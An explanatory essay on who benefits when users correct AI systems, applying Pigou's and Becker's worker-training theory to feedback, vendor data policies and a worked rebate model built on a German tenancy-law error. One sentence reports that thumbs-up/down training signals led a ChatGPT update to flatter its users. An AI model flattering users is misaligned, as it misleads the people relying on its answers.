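# Who captures the value of users correcting AI systems during deployment

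## What happens to a correction after a user makes it

A correction is anything a user does that shows an AI system's output or action was wrong or could be better, such as rewriting a paragraph, rephrasing a request, refusing to let a program run, or complaining to the company behind the product. Corrections take effort and contain information that could improve the system, but the user who makes one may not benefit from the improvement. The benefit can go to the company that sells the system, to other users, to an employer, or to nobody. Labour economists recognise a version of this problem in worker training, where an employer may pay for a skill that the worker then takes to a competitor.

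For example, a lawyer in Germany might represent a tenant who objected by email after the landlord gave notice in February 2025. The lawyer asks an AI tool to draft a letter, and the draft concedes that the objection was invalid because section 574b of the German Civil Code requires a document signed by hand. That requirement ended on 1 January 2025, and an email is now enough. The lawyer notices the error, looks up the current text and fixes the letter.

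The tenant's case is one of 312 questions in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), which tests how language models handle changes in German statutes. On the 115 questions about amendments made after the models' training data ended, two models from 2025 reached the right conclusion 40% and 24% of the time when relying only on their training. Neither gave fully correct reasoning on any of these questions. When the models were given the statute as it stood on the relevant date, the share of right conclusions rose to between 83% and 87%. Newer models are trained on more recent law, but legislatures keep amending statutes after any model's training data end.

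Several parties have a stake in what the lawyer does next. She is the user, and her firm, which holds the contract, is the customer. The vendor trains the model or sells a product built on it, and can change that model or product for all its users. In legal work the vendor is often two companies, one that sells the drafting tool and another that supplies the model. Other customers include the landlord's lawyers, who may get the same wrong answer next week. The public also has a stake, including courts, regulators, and tenants who ask a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer.

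### Six ways to correct the same mistake

| Correction | What the lawyer does | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | Deletes the sentence and types in the current rule | Old and new wording, if the tool has access to the finished letter; no reason |
| Retry | Asks again, perhaps in different words | A second request that resembles the first |
| Thumbs-down | Clicks the button under the draft | One negative vote, often with the conversation attached |
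| Stopped or rejected action | Refuses when the tool asks to email the letter to the landlord | A refusal, tied to one action |
| Standing instruction | Tells the tool always to check which version of a statute was in force on the date of the facts | A rule in plain words, for future use |
| Report | Writes to the firm's IT department, the vendor or a regulator | A description of the fault, addressed to somebody who can act on it |

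Users rely heavily on corrections that take little effort. In a small survey of chatbot users, *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) found that 94% usually correct a mistake by sending a follow-up message, and 71% by editing and resending an earlier prompt. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users for *Feedback by Design* and heard about similar methods, as well as many cases of giving up. One user fixed poor answers by hand because it was "faster to do it myself than to keep prompting".

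Users treat a thumbs-down and a report as different kinds of complaint. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, watched 13 eBay customers try out a feedback tool. When an answer was unhelpful, people went straight to the thumbs. In a more serious scenario, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report the problem. A vendor that counts only votes will therefore miss some of the worst cases, and the votes it does count won't show whether an answer cited a repealed statute or was just clumsily worded.

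### Weights, memory and instructions

Whether the lawyer's correction can spread depends on which part of the system it reaches. A language model's weights are billions of numbers, set by training, that determine what text the model produces from the text it receives. Customers of the same model normally share the same weights, which stay fixed during use, so the lawyer's correction can change them only through further training. Stored memory usually consists of notes about a user, a project or an earlier mistake, which software saves outside the model and adds to the model's input when they seem relevant. Instructions are also text that the model reads before it starts work, but the vendor, the firm or the lawyer wrote them for that purpose. Once a note or instruction is removed, the model behaves as it did before.

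A correction trained into the model's weights can reach every customer, while one saved as a note or an instruction helps only those whose software loads it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the manual page for a programming assistant, that group can be one person, one project team or everybody in an organisation. The model mostly follows notes and instructions but isn't bound by them, so a customer that wants to rule out an action altogether has to block it in separate settings.

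Other users can benefit from a correction even if the vendor doesn't retrain the model. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on 209 questions about French tax law, and the right answer to all but one of them does not appear in current law. On average, the models answered 3.0% correctly from memory, 2.7% with a search tool over current law, and 98.3% with a search tool over a database of every dated version of each article. The first two scores are low partly because the researchers had excluded any question a model could already answer. Even so, the jump suggests that a vendor could fix the lawyer's problem for all its customers by adding such a database to its product, without changing the model's weights.

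Shared notes can do something similar. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had an AI agent serve simulated bank customers. After each failure, they gave it the correct sequence of actions, which it condensed into a written rule. With one model, the agent succeeded 2.6 times as often as it did without memory. Notes written by one model also helped another. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and their corrections were always accurate, whereas a busy lawyer's will sometimes be wrong. Still, the result suggests that how widely a lesson spreads depends largely on who is allowed to read the notes, which the vendor and the customer decide.

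Vendors have practical reasons to prefer storing corrections as text rather than in the model's weights. Knowledge in weights is hard to inspect, hard to delete and expensive to update, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), so most deployed agents keep their memory outside the model. *Route to Remember* (2026) proposes training patterns common to thousands of users into the weights and keeping individual facts in text. That roughly matches the difference between general and specific corrections. A general correction, such as the change to section 574b, would help many customers, while a specific one, such as the firm's preferred way of addressing landlords, is useful only to the customer who made it.

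### Where the correction ends up

In the simplest case, the correction is lost when the session closes. Some users choose this by using ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, where conversations leave no history, create no memories and aren't used to train models, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The tenant still gets a correct letter, and the lawyer has learned something about the statute and the tool. Her firm, the vendor and everybody else learn nothing from the correction, so the tool may well make the same mistake for her tomorrow.

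If the tool has a memory, the correction can stay with the user. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes a research assistant that stores each corrected passage and adds it to the prompt for every later output in that workspace, with an instruction to use the new wording instead of the old. The lawyer would no longer have to repeat herself, but a colleague in another workspace would still get the repealed rule. Storing the answer instead of the method can also cause errors. If the tool has stored a note that an email is enough, it will give the wrong answer about an objection from 2023, when an email wasn't enough.

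The employer's logs are a better place to find a lesson, if somebody looks. A firm that keeps drafts next to final letters could notice that a dozen of its lawyers have corrected the same section, and write one instruction for all of them. It could even train a model on the differences. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats the edits in such logs as a natural source of training data. But *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of doctors' changes to AI-written clinical notes, warns against assuming every edit is correct. Our lawyer may have both replaced the repealed rule and softened the tone for a nervous client, and the log records the two changes in the same way.

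Other firms learn nothing from these logs, and often the vendor doesn't either. Harvey, a vendor of AI tools for lawyers, states in its *Privacy Center* that it does not use customers' documents, queries or outputs to train models or improve its products, and that its contracts forbid its model suppliers from doing so. This confidentiality makes the tool acceptable to law firms, but it also keeps a correction inside the firm that made it. Even that firm may lose the evidence of the correction, because Harvey destroys uploaded files when a retention period set by the customer ends.

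Where the vendor offers a thumbs-down button, clicking it can make a conversation available for training that would otherwise be excluded. For its business products, Anthropic does not train on customers' conversations by default, but when a user clicks the button, it stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. A stored conversation is used only if an engineer or a training process selects it, and the user has no obvious way to find out whether that happened. Some of the eBay customers whom Frik and colleagues interviewed suspected that nobody would read what they sent.

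A vendor that uses a correction may apply it to the product around the model or to the model's weights. Thomson Reuters' *Security information for CoCounsel Tax, Audit & Accounting* permits the company to use customers' queries and documents to design better prompts, fix bugs and refine its search, but not to train models. CoCounsel products had a million users by February 2026 (LawNext, *CoCounsel Reaches 1 Million Users*, 2026), so one improved search filter could help many people who never noticed a problem. OpenAI does train models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, so a tenant's lawyer who corrects ChatGPT there could end up helping the landlord's side.

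A correction to one vendor's model does not directly benefit customers of rival vendors. Outsiders also can't recover what the model learned by inspecting its weights, because its knowledge is spread across billions of parameters. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as one of the main drawbacks of storing knowledge in weights. A single correction has little influence in a large pool of feedback, and the pool as a whole can push a model in the wrong direction. Frik and colleagues note that in 2025 OpenAI named a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one cause of an update that led ChatGPT to flatter its users.

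Publishing a correction is the only way to make it available to everyone, including rival vendors and regulators. Law has an unusually good example in a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that it lists more than 2,000 court decisions involving material fabricated by AI, over 800 of them concerning licensed lawyers. But these corrections mostly came too late, after the errors had reached a judge. The database omits bad citations that lawyers catch before filing, so it can't show how often the tools make errors or how often users correct them.

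### What correcting costs

The lawyer first has to notice that the rule was repealed, which is hard because section 574b exists and the draft cites it without qualification. Checking takes longer. A free search can expose an invented case, but Hicks points out that catching a real decision that a later court has overturned usually takes a paid research service, and catching a real decision cited for the wrong point takes a careful reading. The lawyer's firm either pays for the time she spends on this or bills the tenant for it.

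Users who notice an error may still find it hard to explain. Several of the people whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed could tell that an answer was wrong but struggled to say why, and one described spending hours giving the system the right context. Finally, the user has to disclose information, because the vendor needs the tenant's facts to understand the complaint. A click can also send more than the user intended. At OpenAI, a rating may release the entire conversation for training even if the user has opted out. For lawyers, disclosure can be a question of professional duty. ComplexDiscovery describes California's Senate Bill 574, which legislators had until 31 August 2026 to pass, as containing a confidentiality test that depends on who can access what a lawyer enters into an AI system.

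The lawyer has good reasons of her own to find the fault and fix it. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to take a course on the technology and set up safeguards at her firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). No court will punish a lawyer for failing to tell the vendor. Once the letter is right, explaining the fault and handing over the context mostly benefit other people, so it is unsurprising that in one dataset cited by Sharma and colleagues, fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback. That figure can't include the silent edits users made elsewhere. The question is who does the work of correcting, who benefits from it, and how many errors go uncorrected or unreported because those are different people.

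## Who pays for training workers: the economic theory

When a firm trains its workers, someone else may collect the benefit, as may also happen when users correct an AI system. In 1912 the British economist Arthur Pigou argued that this risk would lead firms to train too little. According to *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999), he reasoned that trained workers can quit and take their skills to other employers.

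In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou distinguishes between an investment's private net product, which goes to the investor, and its social net product, which also includes what everyone else gains. A tenant farmer near the end of a lease has little reason to improve the soil, because the landlord will keep the improvement. An inventor who can neither patent an idea nor keep it secret soon loses the extra reward to the public as prices fall.

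Suppose an untrained worker produces 500 a year and earns 500. A course costs the firm 100 and raises the worker's output to 650 the following year. To recover the cost that year, the firm can pay the worker at most 550. But a rival that spent nothing on the course could offer 560 and still make a profit of 90, and another could offer 570. In *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lectures 7-9* (Acemoglu, 2024), this bidding continues until the wage reaches the worker's full output of 650, so the firm recovers nothing. A firm that expects this won't run the course, even though the course would raise output by 150 at a cost of 100.

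### Becker's answer: the trainee pays

Pigou's argument looks only at the firm's reasons to invest and leaves out the worker's. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, put the worker back in. Economists usually assume that in a competitive market the wage equals the worker's marginal product, meaning the value the worker adds to output, in every period. Training links the periods, because a firm may lose money on a worker now and make it back later. Becker therefore required only that the firm's total receipts from a worker equal its total spending, after discounting future sums to their present value. If the firm trains only in the first period, the condition becomes:

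MP′ + G = W + C

- MP′ is what the trainee could have produced in the first period by doing nothing but work.
- W is the trainee's wage in that period.
- C is the full cost of training, which includes both the money spent on it and the output lost while the trainee is learning.
- G is the firm's later return. It adds up the gap between what the worker produces and what the worker earns in each later period, discounted to the present.

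General training raises a worker's productivity at many employers. Becker's examples are a machinist trained in the army, whose skills steel and aircraft firms can use, and a doctor who trains at one hospital and can work at others. If the training is perfectly general and the labour market is competitive, the wage other firms would pay the worker rises by exactly as much as the worker's output. The training firm has to match that wage, so the gap between output and wage is zero in every later period. This makes G zero and reduces the equation to W = MP′ − C.

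In the example, the worker accepts 400 instead of 500 during the training year and earns 650 instead of 500 the year after, paying 100 to gain 150. The firm has paid nothing on balance, so it loses nothing if the worker leaves. The course goes ahead, and there is no underinvestment for a government to correct.

Some careers do follow this pattern. Acemoglu mentions securities brokers, often with business degrees, who work for close to the minimum wage until they qualify. Becker's example of an organisation that ignored the rule was the American military, which paid for much of its recruits' training and then paid skilled personnel less than civilian employers did. Recruits joined readily but left once trained, and those with the most marketable skills were the least likely to re-enlist. Well over 90% of American airline pilots at the time had learned much of their flying in the armed forces.

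Becker also rejected a comparison between training and research. Every competitor may copy an invention that a firm can't patent or conceal, but nobody can use a worker's skill without the worker's consent. The worker automatically owns the result of the training and can charge for it, and so has a reason to pay for the training.

### Training that only one employer can use

Specific training, such as learning how a particular organisation works, raises a worker's productivity only at the employer that gives it. If the same course is specific, the worker produces 650 at this firm but can still earn only 500 elsewhere. The firm can go on paying 500, so G is 150, which exceeds the cost of 100 by 50. As the equation implies, competition for recruits would raise the starting wage to 550, passing that surplus to the worker. But the worker has no reason to pay for the course, because it does not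 raise the wage other firms would offer.

Much real training is partly general and partly specific. Becker treats it as the sum of the two parts, and expects the firm to pay a larger share of the cost when the specific part is larger.

If the worker has a 0.4 probability of leaving after the course, the firm can expect a return of only 90 (60% of 150), so it won't spend 100 on training. The worker won't contribute the missing 10 either, because they get no return. The skill becomes useless when the worker leaves, so nobody else gains from the course, and it is worth running only if the probability of leaving is below one third.

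However, the probability of leaving depends on the wage. Suppose the firm promises 560 after training, 60 more than the worker could earn elsewhere, and this halves the probability of leaving to 0.2. The course is now worth 120 on average, of which the firm expects 72 and the worker 48. If the firm pays 60 of the cost and the worker pays 40 by accepting a starting wage of 460, both expect to gain.

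Becker derived cost sharing by the same reasoning. A higher wage after training keeps people in the job, but alone it would attract more trainees than the firm wants, so the firm also shifts part of the cost to them. In his equilibrium, each side's share of the training cost, C, equals its share of the return. If a is the firm's share, the starting wage is W = MP′ − (1 − a)C. For perfectly general training, a is zero.

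Workers also risk losing their share, because the firm may lay them off. The gap between what trained workers produce and what they earn gives them some protection. A worker who produces 650 and earns 560 is still worth keeping if a slump reduces that output by 80, while an untrained worker whose output only just covers the wage is no longer worth keeping. Becker noted that Walter Oi had made a very similar argument in a doctoral dissertation on labour as a "quasi-fixed" factor of production, one whose costs a firm can't simply cut when demand falls.

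In 1981 Masanori Hashimoto worked out how a worker and a firm should divide the return on training when either might end the relationship. Bishop (1988), in *Do Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?*, uses an extension of that model. The firm sets the wage for the period after training before the worker knows what other jobs will turn up and before the firm knows how productive the worker will be. The worker then quits if the wage proves too low, or is dismissed if it proves too high.

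If both sides are equally patient, the employer's share of the return is k/(k + s), where s measures how strongly the wage affects workers' willingness to stay and k measures how strongly it affects the firm's willingness to keep them. The larger share goes to the side that is more likely to end the employment without it. When workers respond three times as strongly as firms, the employer should take a quarter of the return and the worker three quarters.

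### Hold-up

Even if nobody leaves, the firm may fail to recover the cost of specific training. Once it has spent the 100, it can't replace the worker with someone equally productive without paying for another course, so the worker can ask for a raise. If the two have equal bargaining power, they split the extra 150, and the firm gets 75 after spending 100. This is called hold-up. It happens when one party makes an investment it can't take elsewhere and the other then bargains for part of the return. It can also happen to a worker who paid for specific training, because no other employer will bid for the skill.

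Acemoglu shows the general effect with a firm that buys equipment and then bargains over pay. The worker gets a fraction β of the output above the outside wage. The firm has already paid for the equipment, so its cost doesn't enter the bargaining. The firm therefore invests until (1 − β)f′(k) = r, where f′(k) is the output from one more unit of equipment and r is the cost of that unit. Without hold-up, it would invest until f′(k) = r. If β is one half, the firm stops investing when the last unit still produces twice its cost.

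A lower starting wage doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the worker accepts 50 less at first as a contribution to the course. The firm keeps that money whether or not it runs the course, so running it still means spending 100 to gain 75. The firm and the worker would need a contract that fixes both the training and the later wage. A court would have to be able to check whether the training took place, and neither side could be able to reopen the deal afterwards.

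Long-term contracts could help with quitting too. A worker who can't leave has, in effect, only specific skills, so Becker expected firms to pay for all kinds of training under such contracts. But American courts mostly treated these contracts as a form of involuntary servitude. The contracts could also specify hours but not the quality of the work, so an unhappy worker could perform badly until the employer gave up. In *Does Poaching Distort Training?*, Moen and Rosen find that when finding a job takes time, poaching doesn't distort training if a firm and its workers can coordinate efficiently, for instance through a long-term contract. Without such coordination, turnover is too high and workers get too little general training.

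### Where Becker's solution breaks down

Becker's solution for general training works only if the worker gets the training that the lower wage paid for. Suppose the worker accepts 400 on the promise of a course worth 100. The firm can keep the 100 and put the worker on routine tasks instead. It has no reason to provide the course, since any general skill the worker gains will raise the wage it has to pay next year. Outsiders can't easily observe what happens inside the firm, so the worker may be unable to prove that it broke its promise. Expecting this, the worker refuses to start for less than 500. The firm then offers no training, which is the result Pigou feared.

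The trainee may also be unable to afford the wage cut. If training costs 100, a trainee who produces only 80 while learning can't cover it even by working for nothing. A trainee who produces 500 but needs 450 for rent and food can give up only 50. A loan would solve this, but lenders don't know which trainees will succeed or how hard they will work afterwards. Bishop adds that minimum wages and union contracts can rule out a low starting wage even when the worker would accept it.

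Acemoglu and Pischke note that if credit is the only obstacle, better loan markets may be a more direct remedy than training subsidies. But neither of these failures gives the firm a reason to pay. As long as rival employers bid trained workers' wages up to the full value of their output, the theory predicts that firms will spend none of their own money on general skills.

### Firms that pay for general skills anyway

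The German apprenticeship system is the best-documented exception. Firms follow a prescribed curriculum and apprentices take a demanding outside exam, so most of the training is useful to other employers. Using a 1991 survey by Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Training, Acemoglu and Pischke estimate that an apprentice cost a firm about DM 29,600 a year on average and did work worth about DM 11,700 at skilled workers' wages.

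The estimated net cost of an apprenticeship depends on whether trainers' pay counts as a cost and on how one values the apprentice's work. Many trainers also do ordinary work, and the firm would arguably employ them anyway. Valuing an apprentice's work at skilled wages understates it if skilled workers produce more than they earn, so Acemoglu and Pischke also tried doubling its value.

| Trainers counted | Value of apprentice's work | Net cost per year, all firms (DM) | Net cost per year, firms with 500 or more employees (DM) |
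|---|---|---|---|
| All | Skilled wages | 17,862 | 25,381 |
| Full-time only | Skilled wages | 6,340 | 17,886 |
| All | Twice skilled wages | 6,151 | 15,070 |
| Full-time only | Twice skilled wages | −5,371 | 7,575 |

Large firms paid for training under every assumption, but under the assumptions in the last row, a firm with fewer than ten employees made more than DM 10,000 a year from each apprentice. The evidence against Becker therefore comes mainly from large employers, and apprentices in small firms may well have paid for their own training.

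In the 1990s, most large American temporary-help agencies taught computer and typing skills to anyone who wanted to learn, before sending them to a client. The skills were useful in offices everywhere, and trainees had no obligation to stay with the agency. The agency covered all the direct expenses, but trainees bore part of the cost because they weren't paid for the hours they spent learning.

Evidence on pay supports the same conclusion. If trainees pay for general training, their wages should start low and then rise faster than their productivity, because the firm no longer deducts the cost of teaching them. Bishop found the opposite among small and medium-sized American firms. In jobs that employers said taught skills useful elsewhere, productivity after subtracting training costs grew four to five times as fast as pay during the first two years. Some of these skills were in practice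 worth more to the current employer, which explains part of the difference, but Bishop concludes that it can't explain all of it.

Bishop and Kang (1996), in *Do Some Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?*, compared new hires for the same job. Those who needed more training started on lower pay, but the difference was too small to cover the extra training cost. Formal training also raised wages more for workers who later left than for those who stayed. Skills specific to the first employer would have lost their value when workers left, so this result fits better with general skills that the first employer had partly paid for.

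Acemoglu and Pischke acknowledge that firms may choose more able people for training. Those people would have earned more without it, so an ordinary wage during training could be a pay cut for them. The wage comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than the German accounts, which measure costs directly. All of these figures are about thirty years old or more, and they show that some firms pay for general skills but don't show how many.

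### Why firms might pay: wage compression

Acemoglu and Pischke explain these cases by dropping the assumption that rival firms will bid a trained worker's wage up to the full value of the worker's output. Changing jobs may be hard, or new employers may be unsure how skilled the worker is. A worker who leaves then earns less than their skills are worth to other firms, so the current employer can keep some of the difference.

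Let τ be the amount of training, f(τ) the worker's output at any firm, v(τ) the wage available outside, and c(τ) the cost of training. The worker and the firm bargain over the gap between output and the outside wage, and the worker gets a fraction β of it. The firm keeps the rest, (1 − β)[f(τ) − v(τ)], and adds training until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − β)[f′(τ) − v′(τ)] = c′(τ)

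For a small increase in training, f′ is the extra output, v′ is the rise in the outside wage, and c′ is the extra cost. The firm invests only if v′ is smaller than f′, meaning that outside wages rise more slowly with training than productivity does. Economists call this wage compression.

It isn't enough for trained workers to earn less than they produce. Suppose β is one half and an untrained worker who produces 500 could earn 440 elsewhere. The course again raises output to 650.

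| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 500 | 650 | +150 |
| Outside wage, without compression | 440 | 590 | +150 |
| Firm's half of the gap | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Outside wage, with compression | 440 | 470 | +30 |
| Firm's half of the gap | 30 | 90 | +60 |

Without wage compression, the firm makes 30 from the worker with or without the course, so it does not provide it. With compression, it would contribute up to 60. Other firms could use the skill just as well, but their wage offers hardly reflect it. In *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, Acemoglu and Pischke describe this as a distortion that turns technologically general skills into specific ones.

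In this example, the firm would still not pay the full 100, although the course adds 150 to output. More compression also doesn't always lead to more training. If workers are paying for their own courses, a small reduction in the outside reward for skill makes them buy less training. Training rises again only when compression is strong enough for firms to take over the investment.

Minimum wages can reduce or increase training, depending on the labor market. In Becker's competitive market, they reduce it because they limit the wage cut a trainee can accept. In a market with frictions, they can increase it by bringing the pay of the least skilled workers closer to that of more skilled workers, which makes training the least skilled more profitable for a firm. Acemoglu describes the evidence as mixed, but more often showing a positive effect on training.

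### When only the current employer knows who is good

Compression can arise simply because an employer learns things about its workers that other firms don't know. In a model Acemoglu presents, a fraction p of workers are able and produce f(τ) after training, while the others produce nothing. Nobody can tell them apart at the start, but the first employer learns who is able during the training period. Other firms can see how much training a worker has had, but not the worker's ability or whether the worker quit or was dismissed.

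Every low-ability worker ends up looking for another job. So does a fraction λ of the able ones, who dislike their current job and would leave at any wage. Outside employers offer the average output of this mixed group:

v(τ) = λp f(τ) / (λp + 1 − p)

Suppose 80% of workers are able and a quarter of the able ones leave in any case. Out of every 100 workers, 20 able and all 20 low-ability ones are then on the market, so outsiders offer half of what an able worker produces. If training adds 150 to an able worker's output, it adds only 75 to the outside wage. The employer gains the other 75 on each of the 60 able workers who stay, or 45 per trainee. The full benefit is 120 per trainee, because training raises the output of all 80 able workers. The firm would therefore pay for a course costing 40 per trainee but not one costing 100, even though the full benefit exceeds both costs.

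The result depends on able workers gaining more from training than others do. If a course raised everybody's output by the same amount, other employers would pay for the full increase, and the firm would have no reason to invest.

Turnover also affects how much training workers get. When more high-ability workers quit, the average ability of job seekers rises, so outside employers offer higher wages and quitting becomes more attractive. The same economy could therefore settle into either low turnover with plenty of training or high turnover with little. Acemoglu suggests this roughly describes the difference between Germany and the United States.

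German apprentices who left their firms for military service offer a test. Other employers can see that these workers left for the army and not because of poor performance, so those employers should offer them the average output of everybody who completed the training. In the example, that average is 80% of an able worker's output, while able workers who stayed would earn only 50%. According to Acemoglu, the apprentices who left for the military later earned more than those who stayed, even though they were less able on average. This is good evidence that the original employers were paying workers less than they were worth, since the difference in ability alone would have led those who stayed to earn more.

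However, a finding that stayers earn more wouldn't rule out hidden information elsewhere. In a model by Bar-Isaac, Jewitt and Leaver (2019), employers influence what rivals learn about their workers. Competition for recruits leads them to reveal a lot about workers who fit the job badly and little about those who fit it well. Stayers then earn more than leavers on average, and the arrangement gives workers a way to pay for efficient training.

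### How specific training can lead to general training

*The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (Kessler and Lülfesmann, 2002) shows that a firm may pay for general skills even if outside employers reward them in full. In the model, the firm provides both general and firm-specific training. The worker and the firm then divide the total output in proportion to their bargaining power, except that the worker never accepts less than the outside wage.

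Suppose the firm and the worker have equal bargaining power, and the worker's general skills are worth 200 at any firm. If the worker has no specific skills, an equal split would pay only 100, so the worker insists on the outside wage of 200. If the firm adds 50 of general skill, the outside wage rises to 250 and the firm gains nothing, as in Becker's theory. Now suppose the worker also has specific skills worth 400. An equal split of the total pays the worker 300, which is more than the outside wage. Another 50 of general skill raises the total to 650 and the worker's pay to 325. The firm keeps the other 25 of the increase, so it has some reason to pay for the training.

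General training can also weaken hold-up. If it raises the outside wage above the worker's half of the total, the market sets the worker's pay. Any further specific training then raises only the firm's profit, so the firm is more willing to provide it. Kessler and Lülfesmann conclude that if the firm and worker can agree on general training in advance, as in a formal apprenticeship, they may choose more of it than would be efficient if general training were considered alone.

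With equal bargaining power, this works only if specific skills produce at least as much as general ones, which is a demanding condition. Kessler and Lülfesmann argue that their conclusions hold for a wider range of bargaining rules, but the conclusions don't hold for the rule in Acemoglu's model, where the worker gets the outside wage plus a share of the remaining gap. Under that rule, general skill would raise output and the outside wage equally, so the firm's profit wouldn't change. German apprentices also may not acquire enough specific skill for the theory to explain their training. A trainer at a large bank told Acemoglu and Pischke that apprentices there usually had no time to learn about the company's own products.

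## Applying training theory to user corrections

In training theory's terms, the lawyer who corrects the AI model's mistake about the repealed rule is the trainer, and the model is the trainee. The vendor owns the trainee and hires it out, and its other customers, including the landlord's lawyers, are the rival employers. It is as if a firm had to train an agency's temporary staff, and the agency could send the same person to all of the firm's competitors at once.

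| In worker training | In user corrections |
|---|---|
| The firm that gives the training | The user who makes the correction |
| The worker | The AI model, with its stored notes and instructions |
| (Workers own their skills) | The vendor, which owns the model and sells access to it |
| Rival employers | Other customers |
| Specific skill | A lesson useful only to the customer that taught it |
| General skill | A lesson useful to many customers |
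| A worker quits or loses the job | The customer changes vendor, or the vendor withdraws the model |
| The worker accepts a lower wage during training | The vendor pays a rebate, such as a discount |

No published theory treats user corrections in exactly these terms. The mapping and the calculation based on it below are new, but several papers contain some of the parts.

The closest match is *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In its model, a person's effort produces knowledge about that person's own situation and, as a by-product, a little knowledge that everybody can use. In the paper's example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug benefits from getting the system running again. A clear public explanation would help many later developers but bring the engineer very little. The model has no vendor that profits from the shared knowledge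 and could pay for it.

Hagiu and Wright (2020) do include vendors in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. They distinguish learning across users, as when Google Maps predicts traffic from every driver's data, from learning within one user's history, as when a Nest thermostat adapts to a household. This is very close to the distinction between general and specific corrections. But in their model, users generate data just by using the product, so they don't have to decide whether a correction is worth the trouble.

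Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, separates knowledge specific to one firm from knowledge a vendor will get from the rest of the market anyway. For the second kind, one firm's senior staff are "a rounding error against the vendor's corpus". A firm can therefore stop contributing this common knowledge without making the tool it rents any worse, so it has a good reason to let others do the correcting.

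*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) applies Becker's theory to AI-assisted work, but the trainee is the human worker, whose skills may fade if the AI does most of the job. The paper finds that firms may invest more in skills when workers can change employers, because workers prefer employers that teach them. That result doesn't carry over to corrections, because an AI model doesn't choose its customers for what they will teach it.

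### What a correction is worth, and to whom

Suppose a user is deciding whether to correct an AI system. The decision depends on seven quantities:

- c is the cost of making the correction.
- s is what the lesson will be worth to the user in later work.
- λ is the probability of separation before the user gets that benefit.
- g is the gain to each of the system's N users if the vendor learns the lesson.
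- φ is the probability that the vendor does learn it.
- α is the share of the general gain that the vendor captures, for example by charging more.
- r is the rebate the vendor pays for the correction.

The expected returns, before subtracting the cost of correcting, are then:

| Who | Return |
|---|---|
| The user | (1 − λ)s + φ(1 − α)g + r |
| The vendor | φαNg − r |
| Society | (1 − λ)s + φNg |

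The rebate doesn't count toward the social return because it only moves money from the vendor to the user. Each of the other users also gains φ(1 − α)g without doing anything.

The following numbers are invented. Explaining the change to section 574b takes $5 worth of the lawyer's time. It would save her $8 of work later, but there is a 50% chance she will stop using the tool first. The tool has a million users, and each would gain a tenth of a cent from her correction. The vendor learns from one correction in fifty and captures half of the resulting gain.

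Correcting the tool would cost the lawyer $5. She doesn't do it because she can expect only $4 from her own later work and a thousandth of a cent from the general improvement. But the general improvement is worth $20 on average to everybody together, which brings the social return to $24, or $19 after her costs. The vendor alone would gain $10. A $1 rebate is just enough to change her mind, and it leaves the vendor with $9. With a $2 rebate, she comes out $1 ahead and the vendor still keeps $8.

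Economists call this kind of payment a Pigouvian subsidy, after Pigou, who proposed using subsidies and taxes to correct such gaps between private and social returns. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) uses the term for payments to people who leave their data in a trained model when they could have it removed. Every user benefits from the model's accuracy, so each is tempted to withdraw their own data and rely on everyone else's.

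A vendor also has reason to pay for a correction, but only up to its own share of the benefit. If the correction cost $19, the lawyer would need another $15 to break even, and the vendor would offer no more than $10. The correction would not happen, although society would gain $5 from it.

| Change to the example | User's return without a rebate | Social return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | $24 | A rebate of $1 is enough |
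| The user is certain to stay (λ = 0) | $8 | $28 | The user corrects unpaid |
| The vendor discards feedback (φ = 0) | $4 | $4 | No correction, and none is worth making |
| The vendor captures nothing (α = 0) | $4 | $24 | The vendor has no reason to pay |
| The tool has 10,000 users | $4 | $4.20 | No correction, and none is worth making |

If the vendor discards feedback, the $20 general gain disappears and the lawyer is right not to give feedback. A shortage of feedback may therefore be a sensible response to a vendor that ignores it. The vendor also has too little reason to improve how it uses feedback. Doubling φ to 0.04 would add $20 to the value of each correction, but only $10 of that would go to the vendor. If reading and testing corrections more carefully cost $12 per correction, the vendor wouldn't do it. A firm that must share the return on its equipment with its workers underinvests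 for the same reason.

Many corrections are useless, so a vendor that pays for all of them can lose money. If a useful correction is worth $10, the vendor pays $1 for every submission, and a share u of submissions is useful, it makes an average of 10u − 1 dollars on each and breaks even when u is 0.1. Payment may lower u, since users earn the same dollar for a careless click as for a careful explanation. Some useful submissions would also have arrived without payment. If half of them would have, the break-even share doubles to 0.2.

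Paying only for useful corrections would be better, but the lawyer can't tell whether hers was useful, and the vendor may not know either. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, point out that once a model has been trained on a contribution, any estimate of the contribution's effect is approximate and open to dispute. The lawyer would be in much the same position as a worker who accepts low pay in return for a course that outsiders can't observe.

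### How the trainee leaves

When a trained worker quits, the old employer loses the skill and the new one gains it. The outcome is less clear when a customer leaves an AI system, because what the system learned from their corrections can stay with it, disappear, or keep helping other users after the customer has gone.

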